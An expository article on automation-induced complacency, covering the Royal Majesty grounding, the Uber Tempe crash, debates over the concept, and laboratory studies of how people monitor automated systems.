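# Automation-induced complacency: why people check a machine less when they have other work, and how the tendency is measured

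## The grounding of the Royal Majesty and what complacency means

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, automation-induced complacency means that people supervising an automated system check it less than the situation warrants, and so miss its failures or notice them late. The word "complacency" entered aviation safety in the 1970s. Researchers have since applied it to ships, control rooms, air traffic control and cars, and recently to people who review the output of AI systems. They usually claim that the tendency is strongest when the machine rarely fails and the person has other work to do. They disagree about whether complacency is a cause of missed failures or just another name for them.

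The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows the behaviour in unusual detail. At 22:25 on 10 June 1995 the ship, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were in the shipping lanes 17 miles away. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could rule out most ordinary explanations, because the weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the officers were experienced and had slept. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the problem began with a cable fault.

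The ship took its position from a GPS receiver with an antenna on the roof of the bridge. The antenna cable lay unsecured where crew members sometimes walked, and someone had painted over it at least twice. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable separated from its connector. Investigators found no other damage to it and could not establish what had pulled it loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do. It now estimated the ship's position from the last known position, speed and compass heading. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind slowly pushed the ship off its track for the remaining 33 hours or so of the voyage.

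The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, signaled the change with a one-second chirp about as loud as a wristwatch's. Two small abbreviations, SOL and DR, then stayed on its screen to show that the satellite position was no longer valid. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had connected nothing to it. It flagged its positions as invalid in the data it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot's manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to read the flag.

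One more safeguard failed. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and the same speed log. They agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm stayed silent while the ship drifted off course.

The officers had other ways to find out. A separate receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system based on land radio stations, was working and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, treated it as a backup to use only if the GPS failed. The navigator and the chief officer testified that they compared the two receivers from time to time, and the chief officer recalled a difference of about a mile on the afternoon of the accident. That is hard to reconcile with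 the error of at least 15 miles that the master discovered a few hours later. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the electronic map without independently checking it. The depth alarm could also have warned them, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

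There were also signs outside the ship that it was off course. In the early evening the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. Glare kept him from seeing it, but he accepted it as the right buoy because the displays showed the ship on course. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck many miles to the west. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". During his watch the lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights that are not normally visible from the lanes, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but took no action.

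The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. It also lists the cruise line's failure to train them, faults in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. Investigators thought that three and a half years of good service from the GPS may have persuaded the officers that they didn't need a second source. They also suspected that the officers had learned to ignore SOL and DR, because the abbreviations had appeared during many brief losses of signal. STN Atlas's manual had warned that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The word "complacency" doesn't appear in the findings, but a footnote cites a 1993 experiment with the word in its title.

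By 2019 the NTSB was using the word "complacency" freely. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and the driving system, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. When the system registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design relied on the operator to act. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have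 had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency" as a contributing factor.

### Supervising, trusting and relying

Both accidents involve people whose job had changed from operating to supervising. An officer who operates a ship gathers information about its position and uses it to steer. On the Royal Majesty the equipment did both, and the officer only had to check that it did them properly. In Tempe the operator had to drive only if something went wrong. Supervising is less work for long stretches, but it requires a person to keep looking for a failure that almost never happens.

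Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a machine will do its job, while reliance is the behaviour of letting it do the job without stepping in. The two often occur together, but not always. An officer may trust the GPS completely and still read the Loran-C every half hour because the rules require it. Another may doubt the GPS and rely on it anyway because he has no time to check. Overreliance, the NTSB's word in 1997, is reliance beyond what the machine's performance justifies. The term describes what the officers did, whether or not they trusted the equipment.

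Researchers now mostly use "complacency" to mean checking a machine too little. The officers read the coordinates on the receiver every hour but did not attend to the two abbreviations on the same screen. A related idea is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's alert or advice instead of looking at the other available information. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced it in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996). People can be complacent about a machine that gives no messages, such as a quietly running pump, whereas automation bias arises with equipment that is meant to give alerts or advice, when people let a message, or the lack of one, replace their own search.

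Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The Royal Majesty's officers had come to depend on the autopilot's position alarm and were reassured when it stayed silent. The NTSB compared this with the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines flight at Romulus, Michigan, where the crew tried to take off in the wrong configuration. They had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats themselves. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice or false alert. On the Royal Majesty, the display showed the ship at the entrance to the lanes, so the chief officer took the target for the entrance buoy and told the master that the ship had passed it. This is close to a commission error but not a pure case, because the display showed a position and did not recommend anything.

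In practice the concepts overlap. If nobody looks at the GPS screen and no alarm sounds, the missed failure is an omission error and may also result from complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and treated complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

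The accidents are weaker evidence for the other half of the usual claim, that people check less when they have other work. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the officers on the Royal Majesty were overloaded, and the manual's warning was about a navigator with too little to do. In Tempe, the operator was watching a television show by choice, not as part of her job. Uber had increased her workload a few months earlier by removing the second operator from its cars, which left one person to watch the road and make notes on a tablet, but she was not using the tablet in the moments before the crash. If multiple-task load matters, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The first laboratory demonstration was the 1993 experiment cited in that NTSB footnote.

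### Definitions of complacency

The oldest definition of complacency in regular use dates from 1976 and comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme in which pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents in confidence. It describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that can lead to non-vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The NTSB still quoted this definition, from a later NASA publication, in the Tempe report.

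The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a way of behaving (non-vigilance) and a judgment that the person's belief was "unjustified". A reader of an incident report can often tell that a pilot did not look at an instrument, but it is much harder to establish that he felt satisfied with himself. It is also hard to judge fairly whether his belief was unjustified once everyone knows that the system had failed. On the afternoon of 10 June 1995, for example, the officers' assumption that the GPS was working was based on more than three years of experience.

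Earl Wiener, an American researcher on cockpit automation, made the psychological part more specific in *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* (1981), where he described complacency as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". The phrase comes from medicine, where a doctor's index of suspicion is his readiness to consider that a patient may have a particular disease. It fits the chief officer fairly well, since he had an unconfirmed radar target and it did not occur to him that it might be the wrong buoy. Wiener's definition leaves out self-satisfaction, which was never essential, because an anxious person can also fail to suspect the right thing. But it still defines complacency as a state of mind, which an observer has to infer from something else.

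By 2010 there were many definitions of complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey identified three features that most of them shared: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has an observable effect on performance, usually a missed malfunction or a very late reaction to one. This account no longer includes feelings or suspicion, only behaviour that could in principle be recorded.

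It is hard to choose a standard for adequate checking. On the Royal Majesty there were at least three candidates. A company circular required officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify a method. The master wanted a plot every hour. Traditional seamanship called for two independent sources of position. The officers met the master's standard, but they took every position from the same faulty receiver. Plotting from that receiver every five minutes would have made them no safer. So a useful standard has to cover what people look at as well as how often, and only checks against information independent of the machine count. In the chapters that follow, verification means a check of this kind.

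### The objection that complacency is a folk label

Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, have argued that concepts like complacency explain very little. Dekker and Woods raised the issue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). Dekker and Hollnagel used automation-induced complacency as their main example in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They used "folk model" to mean a commonsense notion that has gained scientific standing despite explaining little.

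Dekker and Hollnagel's main objection is that calling the officers complacent only renames the behavior it is supposed to explain. The officers are said to have neglected the Loran-C because they were complacent, but the evidence for their complacency is that they neglected the Loran-C. A proper explanation would break complacency down into parts that can be measured. The circularity also makes the concept impossible to refute, since an officer who misses the failure counts as complacent and one who catches it counts as alert. Because the word fits so easily, people also apply it to situations very different from those in which it was studied. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers study characteristics of performance and spend less effort on inferred states of mind.

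Marc Green makes a similar complaint about the Tempe investigation in *Death By Uber 4*. He regards automation complacency as folk psychology that places the fault in the operator's mind, and he objects that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause but listed Uber only as a contributing factor. His objection to the ranking is fair, but the NTSB also criticised Uber for removing the second person from the car, rarely reviewing the video from inside the cabin, and failing to recognise the risk of complacency. Here the concept helped the investigators hold Uber responsible for a foreseeable weakness in its employees.

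The NTSB's own use of the word gives the critics a better example. Its 2019 report cites the grounding of the Royal Majesty as evidence of automation complacency, although the 1997 findings mentioned only overreliance and poor monitoring, and no new facts about the voyage had come to light. The relabelling is legitimate if complacency means inadequate monitoring, which is roughly how the later report defines it, but then complacency cannot also explain why the monitoring was inadequate. The statement that the Tempe operator's distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency" seems to treat complacency as both the inadequate monitoring and its cause. The camera recorded where she looked, but not a complacent state that made her look there.

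Parasuraman answered the critics with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They defended the three constructs in the title, so the reply addresses complacency mostly through its discussion of trust. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can build computational models of them. They also insisted that the constructs are distinct from performance. Two people may perform a task equally well while one is working close to his limit, and a measure of workload can reveal the difference before either makes a mistake. A concept that makes such predictions can be proved wrong, which the critics had said was impossible for a folk model.

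This is a persuasive defence of laboratory work, but it helps accident investigators much less, because they usually have a missed failure, some testimony and no separate measurements. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests, since defining complacency by monitoring rates means defining it by performance, which is what Dekker and Hollnagel had asked for.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to record checking separately from the failure that the person missed. They can track eye movements or log each time someone opens a screen with the raw data. They also need a standard for adequate checking, set before anyone knows the outcome. Without one, they cannot tell neglect from a sensible decision to direct limited attention elsewhere, and some researchers argue that checking a reliable machine less is often rational. They also need to compare how often people miss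 the same fault when they run the task by hand. If people miss it just as often, the automation is not the cause.

To claim that personality makes some people more prone to complacency than others, a researcher also needs a score from before the failure that predicts who will check less. The inquiry into the Royal Majesty had no such scores, and it could establish how often the officers had looked at the Loran-C only by asking them.

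## The 1993 experiment: watching a machine while doing two other tasks

A few years before the 1993 experiment, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for complacency in the laboratory and mostly didn't find it. The agency was planning computer aids that would warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its planners accepted that the aids would miss some conflicts and expected controllers to catch those themselves. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested whether people would keep searching once a computer was doing it for them.

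Forty university students with no air traffic control training each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths that did not cross, and a small block of text beside each aircraft gave its identity, altitude and speed. The students had to look for two kinds of event. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was easy to see. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which students could find only by comparing the numbers. Each event lasted 90 seconds or until the student responded, and there were nine every half hour.

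Half of the students worked without help. The others received an alert whenever the computer found two aircraft at the same altitude. The experimenters warned them that the computer would miss a few of these events and that catching the missed ones was an important part of their job. The computer missed two real conflicts per student, one about midway through the first half hour and one near the end of the session. Each session had 24 same-altitude events, so the computer caught about 92% of them.

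Thackray and Touchstone expected students with the aid to miss more of these conflicts and to find them more slowly, especially towards the end. Of the 40 conflicts that the computer missed, the aided students caught 35 and the unaided students caught 36. At the first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds on average and the unaided students took 14. By the last failure, the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. Both groups reported similar declines in attentiveness and similar increases in boredom.

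Thackray and Touchstone suspected that their instructions had kept the aided students alert. The students took the simulation seriously and may have seen themselves mainly as a backup to the computer. Two hours was also a short time compared with a career, and the researchers warned against generalising to systems that hardly ever fail. The design was also limited because each aided student met only two failures, too few to reveal a modest difference in the number missed. The students had nothing to do except watch the radar screen, and searching it for Xs already took them past the altitude figures they needed to compare, so looking for the computer's mistakes took little attention away from anything else.

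### Three tasks on one screen

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 participants in all, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, the simulation had three tasks, two of which participants did by hand. In the tracking task, they used a joystick to keep a drifting marker near the centre of a window. In the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right levels.

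The third task was to monitor engine temperatures and pressures on gauges. Occasionally a reading moved out of its normal range. A computer routine was supposed to detect these malfunctions, and it detected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had to notice the abnormal reading and respond. The main measure was the share of these automation failures that participants detected.

Parasuraman and colleagues defined the automation's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. In the constant-reliability condition, this percentage stayed high throughout for some participants and low throughout for others. In the variable-reliability condition, it alternated between the high and low levels every 10 minutes.

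Sources differ on the exact reliability levels. Parasuraman and Manzey give 88% and 52% in their 2010 review, but a 1997 follow-up by the same three researchers as the 1993 study, using the same three tasks, had levels of 87.5% and 56.25%, meaning the routines caught 14 and 9 of every 16 malfunctions. The 52% is probably a slip for 56%. The difference matters little for the argument, because the poor routine missed nearly half of the malfunctions on either figure.

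Participants in the variable-reliability condition spent half the time with the good routine and half with the poor one. If the two constant-reliability groups were the same size, the constant condition as a whole therefore had as many automation failures as the variable condition. This matters because people tend to miss rare signals more often than common ones, even without automation. The conditions differed in how the failures were spread over time.

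Participants whose automation had variable reliability detected 82% of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability detected 33%, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes under automation. In the other experiment, participants monitored the engines without the tracking or fuel task. They detected nearly every failure, whether reliability was constant or variable.

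Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. The experiment did measure performance, as the number of failures detected, but a missed failure does not show how often the participant looked at the gauges. The participant may have looked too rarely, looked without taking in the reading, or seen the abnormal reading and waited for the routine to deal with it. The researchers inferred a low rate of checking from the misses, and Dekker and Hollnagel later objected to that inference.

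### The case for an attention account

The comparison between the two experiments does support the inference. People who had only the engines to watch could detect almost every failure, so the gauges were readable and the malfunctions were not too subtle. The extra tasks must therefore have caused participants with three tasks to miss failures. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that the manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention and that complacency appears under multiple-task load.

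The manual tasks would draw attention away from the gauges because the marker in the tracking task drifts as soon as the participant neglects it, and the fuel levels change while nobody is managing the pumps. Neglecting the gauges usually has no consequence, because the automated routine catches the malfunction. Over 20 minutes or so, a participant can learn that checking the gauges seldom accomplishes anything and spend the time on work that visibly needs doing. Someone whose routine gets much worse every other 10 minutes has more reason to keep checking.

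Workload cannot fully explain the missed failures, though. Participants whose automation varied in reliability had the same tracking and fuel tasks and still caught most of the failures, so they had enough capacity to watch the gauges. Constant reliability must therefore have changed how people chose to divide their attention, or what they expected to see when they looked.

The 1993 paper explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that a person forms on first meeting something and does not revise because later encounters seem to fit it. When reliability is constant, the routine behaves the same way in every block of time, so the participant soon forms an opinion of it and stops gathering evidence. When reliability varies, the routine's behavior contradicts the participant's first impression within 10 minutes and keeps changing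 after that, which prevents a fixed opinion from forming.

The idea of commitment explains the delay of about 20 minutes and the importance of constancy. It is a weaker explanation for the participants whose routine was constantly poor. A person who forms an early and correct view that a machine misses nearly half of all malfunctions ought to watch it closely. Commitment would have to mean something like losing interest in the machine's performance, whether good or bad, which is harder to believe. The researchers also didn't measure commitment itself, only the conditions that were supposed to produce it and the misses that were supposed to follow.

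The single-task experiment is also less conclusive than it looks, because nearly everyone detected nearly every failure, which left no room for a difference between constant and variable reliability to appear. Participants may have relied on the routine a little more when its reliability was constant and still caught the failures, because a glance at the gauges was enough and they had time to look often. The experiment shows that an easy monitoring task is safe when it is the only task, but not whether a hard one would be.

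### Moving the gauges

The display layout might explain the misses more simply. In the early experiments, the engine gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the centre. Participants looking at the centre may have been unable to read the gauges with their peripheral vision. If so, a better layout would fix the problem, and there would be little need to explain the misses by trust or commitment.

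Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this by putting the automated task in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand and watched the automated engine monitor for failures. The routine was constantly 87.5% reliable for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. The sessions were again 30 minutes long, spread over two days. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the routine off to simulate a catastrophic failure. Participants still monitored poorly when reliability was constant, but not when it varied.

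Duley and colleagues went further in the same year, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, by laying the automated display over the tracking task, so that participants had the gauges in front of them whenever they looked at the marker. The effect persisted here too, which makes the position of the gauges an unlikely explanation. People can look at a display and take in only the part they need, as the officers on the Royal Majesty did with their GPS receiver.

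Unlike the 1993 experiment, the 1997 study gave all its constant-reliability participants the good routine, which missed 2 of every 16 malfunctions. The variable routine missed 2 in 16 at its best and 7 in 16 at its worst, so the variable group met more than twice as many failures in total. This is a weakness, because the extra failures may have helped to keep that group watching. With six people in each group, the study is more useful as a check on the display explanation than as evidence that constancy itself matters.

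Another of its findings fits poorly with the attention account. If people whose automation has constant reliability shift attention from the gauges to the manual tasks, they should do those tasks better than people who keep watching the gauges. Singh and colleagues looked for this trade-off and found no evidence of it. Six people per group may be too few to reveal it. Extra attention may also have helped little if participants were already tracking about as well as they could. But it is possible that some of the attention withdrawn from the gauges did not go to the other tasks. The result does not support the idea, often implied in human-factors writing, that a person has a fixed amount of attention and must direct all of it somewhere.

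### How reliable the machine has to be

The usual claim about complacency is that people check a machine less the better it works. The 1993 experiment compared constant with variable reliability, but May and colleagues tested the claim more directly that year by varying the level of reliability. Participants detected more of the failures when the automation was less reliable, as the claim predicts. Even with the least reliable automation, though, they detected fewer than people who monitored by hand.

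It is hard to compare supervising a machine fairly with doing the same task by hand. Someone who works by hand has to respond to every malfunction, while a supervisor has to respond only to those the machine misses. The supervisor's signals are therefore rarer, and rarity alone makes signals easier to miss. Thackray and Touchstone reduced the problem by comparing how the two groups handled the same conflicts, but their unaided students still had many more events to find. Rarity may therefore explain part of the worse performance with automation in these experiments. That weakens the evidence for the psychological claim that people become less vigilant because they rely on the machine, though it may matter little to a cockpit designer, since reliable automation makes failures rare in practice too.

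Anju Singh, Trayambak Tiwari and Indramani Singh examined the effect of reliability in a larger experiment with 120 people who were not pilots. Each person trained with the automation for 30 or 60 minutes and worked with it at low, moderate or high reliability. High, constant reliability increased complacency, which they defined as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. Because this definition doesn't specify a cause, the result cannot establish why people missed the failures.

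The researchers also asked participants to rate their mental workload before and after. The ratings fell when the automation's reliability was high and unchanging, so the people who did worst at catching failures apparently found the work easier as they went on. Practice may explain some of that. But it seems more likely that they let the automation take over a job they could have kept supervising, which made the session less tiring, than that they were too busy to check.

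In two studies published in 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson again found that highly reliable automation made complacency more likely, particularly when participants had no explanation of the automation's behaviour. If an explanation helps, then how people watch a machine depends on what they believe about it as well as on how many other tasks they have. Premature cognitive commitment was an attempt to describe such a belief. An explanation gives people a reason to expect failures at particular times, which they don't get from experience of a steady machine alone.

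### Does there have to be a second task?

After 1993, many human-factors researchers treated multiple-task load as a condition for complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey still described it that way in 2010. The evidence was the difference in results between doing three tasks and doing one, and the earlier finding of little complacency among students who had only a radar screen to watch. In both single-task settings, however, people could check the machine fairly easily. Checking an engine gauge takes only a glance. Comparing altitudes takes more effort, but the students had two hours with nothing else to do.

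In other jobs, people have only one task. A doctor, for example, may read a heart tracing with a computer's suggested interpretation beside it. To check the suggestion, she has to interpret the tracing herself, which is the work the computer was meant to save her. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) asked whether people in such settings over-rely on automation even without a second task. They used "verification complexity" to mean how demanding it is to check that the automation is correct.

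Lyell and Coiera searched the literature from 1983 to 2015, found 890 papers and kept 40, 6 of them from health care. To be included, a study had to involve people who could have done the task by hand and had some way to verify the automation's output. This excluded cases where people follow a machine because they have no alternative. For each task, Lyell and Coiera recorded whether participants had other tasks at the same time and rated how complex the verification was. They also found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnosis (working out what is wrong), where verification was highly complex. They concluded that automation bias is associated with the cognitive load of making a decision and is not unique to multitasking.

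Lyell and Coiera's review is good evidence that automation bias can occur without a second task, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. They selected studies in which using automation had led to errors, so the review would have left out a single-task experiment in which nobody made an error. They also reported that the literature was fragmented and that few studies had tested the bias statistically against a control condition.

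Some of the disagreement comes from the two terms. The claim about multiple tasks was originally about complacency in monitoring, whereas most of the single-task cases in the review concern automation bias in diagnosis. Both findings could hold if the two phenomena have different conditions. But if the phenomena overlap, as Parasuraman and Manzey held, the results fit together fairly well. People would tend to rely on a machine that is usually right when checking it is difficult or means neglecting another task. A second task would then be one common reason among several for relying on the machine.

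This reconciliation is plausible, but an experiment from the same line of research gives it little support. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes a test of people prescribing medicines with software meant to warn them of errors. The researchers varied the complexity of the tasks and interrupted participants during some of them, expecting both to increase the errors of automation bias. Neither had any effect, although participants made many such errors.

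An interruption differs from a second task because an interrupted participant can return to the prescription and check it, whereas participants in the 1993 experiment had to keep the marker under control without a break. That could explain why interruptions did no harm. It is harder to reconcile the lack of an effect from complexity with the view that automation bias rises with cognitive load. Perhaps even the simpler prescriptions were demanding enough to discourage checking, or perhaps the tasks differed too little in complexity.

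Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured checking more directly than the 1993 detection scores could. They recorded, separately from errors, whether participants opened drug references that would have let them verify a prescription independently of the software. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when they had software that gave wrong advice than when they had no software. Those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. The software reduced checking even though participants were not steering or managing fuel while they prescribed.

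## A single failure, and tests of pilots and air traffic controllers

Even the better of the automated routines in the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues missed one engine malfunction in eight, a failure rate no airline would accept. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. The people watching the gauges in 1993 were also not pilots. Professionals might be more careful, and a failure might be easier to notice if it were the only one. Later researchers tested both possibilities, and the results were not reassuring in either case.

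### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) kept the three-task simulator but had the automated engine monitor fail only once in a 30-minute session, either in the first 10 minutes or in the last 10. One group tracked the marker, managed the fuel and supervised the engine monitor. A second group only supervised the engine monitor. A third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a dull display for a rare signal.

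Most people who had only the engines to watch noticed the failure, but only about half of those with three tasks did. The three-task group also did worse than when they monitored the engines by hand. More of them caught an early failure than a late one, while the engine-only group did equally well in both periods.

The most useful result here is that supervisors with three tasks missed the failure more often than those with one. Both groups had exactly one failure to find, so rarity cannot explain the difference. The weakness of the design is that it records only whether each person caught that one failure, so a figure like "about half" is imprecise unless the groups are large.

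In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Part of the work tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Participants monitored poorly at realistic levels of reliability, and they did worse as they gained experience with the system and when a display took more thought to check. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what appear to be the same experiments, identifies the complexity of the monitoring task as one of the strongest influences on performance.

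The decline with experience suggests that people may not learn to supervise a reliable machine by doing it. Bailey and Scerbo also found that as reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring fell. This fits the idea that trust makes people check less, but reliability could have affected trust and monitoring separately.

A driving experiment by De Waard and colleagues (1999) produced a similar failure rate. Twenty people used a simulator of an automated highway, where the system controlled the car and could hold it in a platoon one second or a quarter of a second behind the vehicle in front. In the emergency test the system malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid closing to 0.1 metres from that vehicle. Only half of the participants did so. The participants' heart rates and their own ratings indicated that automated driving left them less activated and took less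 mental effort than normal driving.

De Waard and colleagues saw this as complacency, but a driver who doesn't take over has not necessarily failed to notice. Participants rated the emergency as the riskiest condition, so some of them may have seen the gap closing and expected the system to deal with it. If many of them did miss the failure, low arousal or drifting attention is a better explanation than competing tasks, because the drivers had a passive role, with no fuel to manage or marker to track.

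### Is the first failure special?

The first-failure effect is people's tendency to handle a machine's first failure worse than later ones, supposedly because the first one teaches them that the machine can fail. A 2021 presentation on the US National Academies website compares the first failure to a "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for a very rare event that people don't consider until it happens, and gives a Tesla crash as the example.

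If the explanation is right, one failure should change what people do. Lee and Moray (1992), among others, found that a single failure can sharply reduce trust in a machine, but behaviour changes less. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of complacency research by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes experiments by Riley on when people choose to use automation. Students used it no less after it had failed, and a third of the pilots he tested kept using it throughout the failure.

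Thackray and Touchstone's radar study, which found little complacency, also fits poorly with the effect. Students who had the computer's help were hardly any faster at finding the last conflict it missed than the first.

The evidence is mixed partly because the effect is hard to test. Each person can have only one first failure, so researchers cannot average over repeated trials. By the time of later failures, people have had more practice but are also more tired, and these changes have opposite effects. Researchers have also measured different things, including trust, use of the machine and response time, and a failure may affect one without affecting the others. Many experiments on reliability varied only the total number of errors and did not analyse when they occurred.

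Molloy and Parasuraman's sessions had only one failure each, and their timing result suggests that the order of failures only partly explains complacency. A long run without failures also seems to contribute, whether or not the person has seen the machine fail before.

### Pilots and controllers

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, discuss two studies of pilots. Singh and colleagues (1998) found complacency in pilots using a simulation like the one in the 1993 experiment. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) used a more realistic flight simulation and general aviation pilots qualified to fly on instruments. These pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system monitored the engines than when they did so themselves. Again, they had other flying tasks to do at the same time.

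The results make inexperience an unlikely explanation for the 1993 findings. Finding out whether expertise helps a little would still require a direct comparison of pilots and novices on the same equipment. A pilot's licence also certifies the ability to fly, which is a different skill from supervising a laboratory program.

Air traffic controllers are a better test because their job is to find aircraft on conflicting courses. *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management* (Metzger, 2001) reports three simulations with professional controllers. Metzger was studying Free Flight, a plan under which controllers would monitor aircraft instead of directing them, and would step in only in emergencies. Controllers find it hard to intervene when they are only monitoring, so designers had proposed a computer aid to detect conflicts.

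Metzger and Parasuraman published two experiments from this line of work in 2005, both with fully qualified, experienced air traffic controllers. When an automated aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better with it and reported less mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better by hand than with the aid.

Eye tracking explains how some controllers missed the conflict. Parasuraman and Manzey report that these controllers had looked at the radar display less often than when they handled the same traffic without the aid. This is much better evidence than the 1993 experiment offered, because Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the checking separately from the misses and also measured how often the controllers looked without help. That baseline only shows how people ordinarily behave, though, and nobody had worked out how often an ideal controller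 would look.

An automated aid can also take up attention when it works as designed. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) used eye tracking in the field to try to explain incidents in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012. Aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow, although the conflict detection tool was working properly. They suggest that controllers who spend time examining the potential conflicts flagged by the tool may have less time to search for conflicts themselves. Such controllers may be working hard and trusting the tool no more than is warranted. A count of their looks at the traffic would show the same drop as for complacent controllers, so researchers also have to record where they looked instead.

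Practice doesn't seem to help either, at least in the amounts that laboratories can offer. In experiments with the multiple-task simulation, up to 60 minutes of it did not reduce complacency. An hour is very little compared with a career, but Bailey and Scerbo's results give no reason to expect that more of the same practice would work. People who practise with a machine that nearly always performs well mostly learn that it performs well. Training that deliberately includes machine failures may have a different effect.

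### Tired watchers and wandering minds

People can miss a failure even when they have no other task. When they watch for rare and unpredictable signals, they usually detect fewer as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Supervising automation is a very similar task, because the failures are usually rare and hard to predict.

Incident reports seem to support this explanation but can't confirm it. Mosier and colleagues, cited by Gouraud and colleagues, analyzed reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System and found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. "Vigilance failure" in such an analysis means nearly the same thing as complacency, and a report that a pilot failed to notice something can't establish whether he was worn out by watching or busy with something else.

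In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people doing the simple vigilance task missed more signals late in the session, as the vigilance decrement predicts. People who only supervised the engines for the same length of time did not get worse, so half an hour of watching the engine monitor was not enough by itself to cause the late misses in the group with three tasks. Fatigue alone also explains the 1993 experiment poorly, since participants whose automation varied in reliability worked as long as the others. These results do not rule out a combined effect, in which tired people cut back first on the task that seems least urgent.

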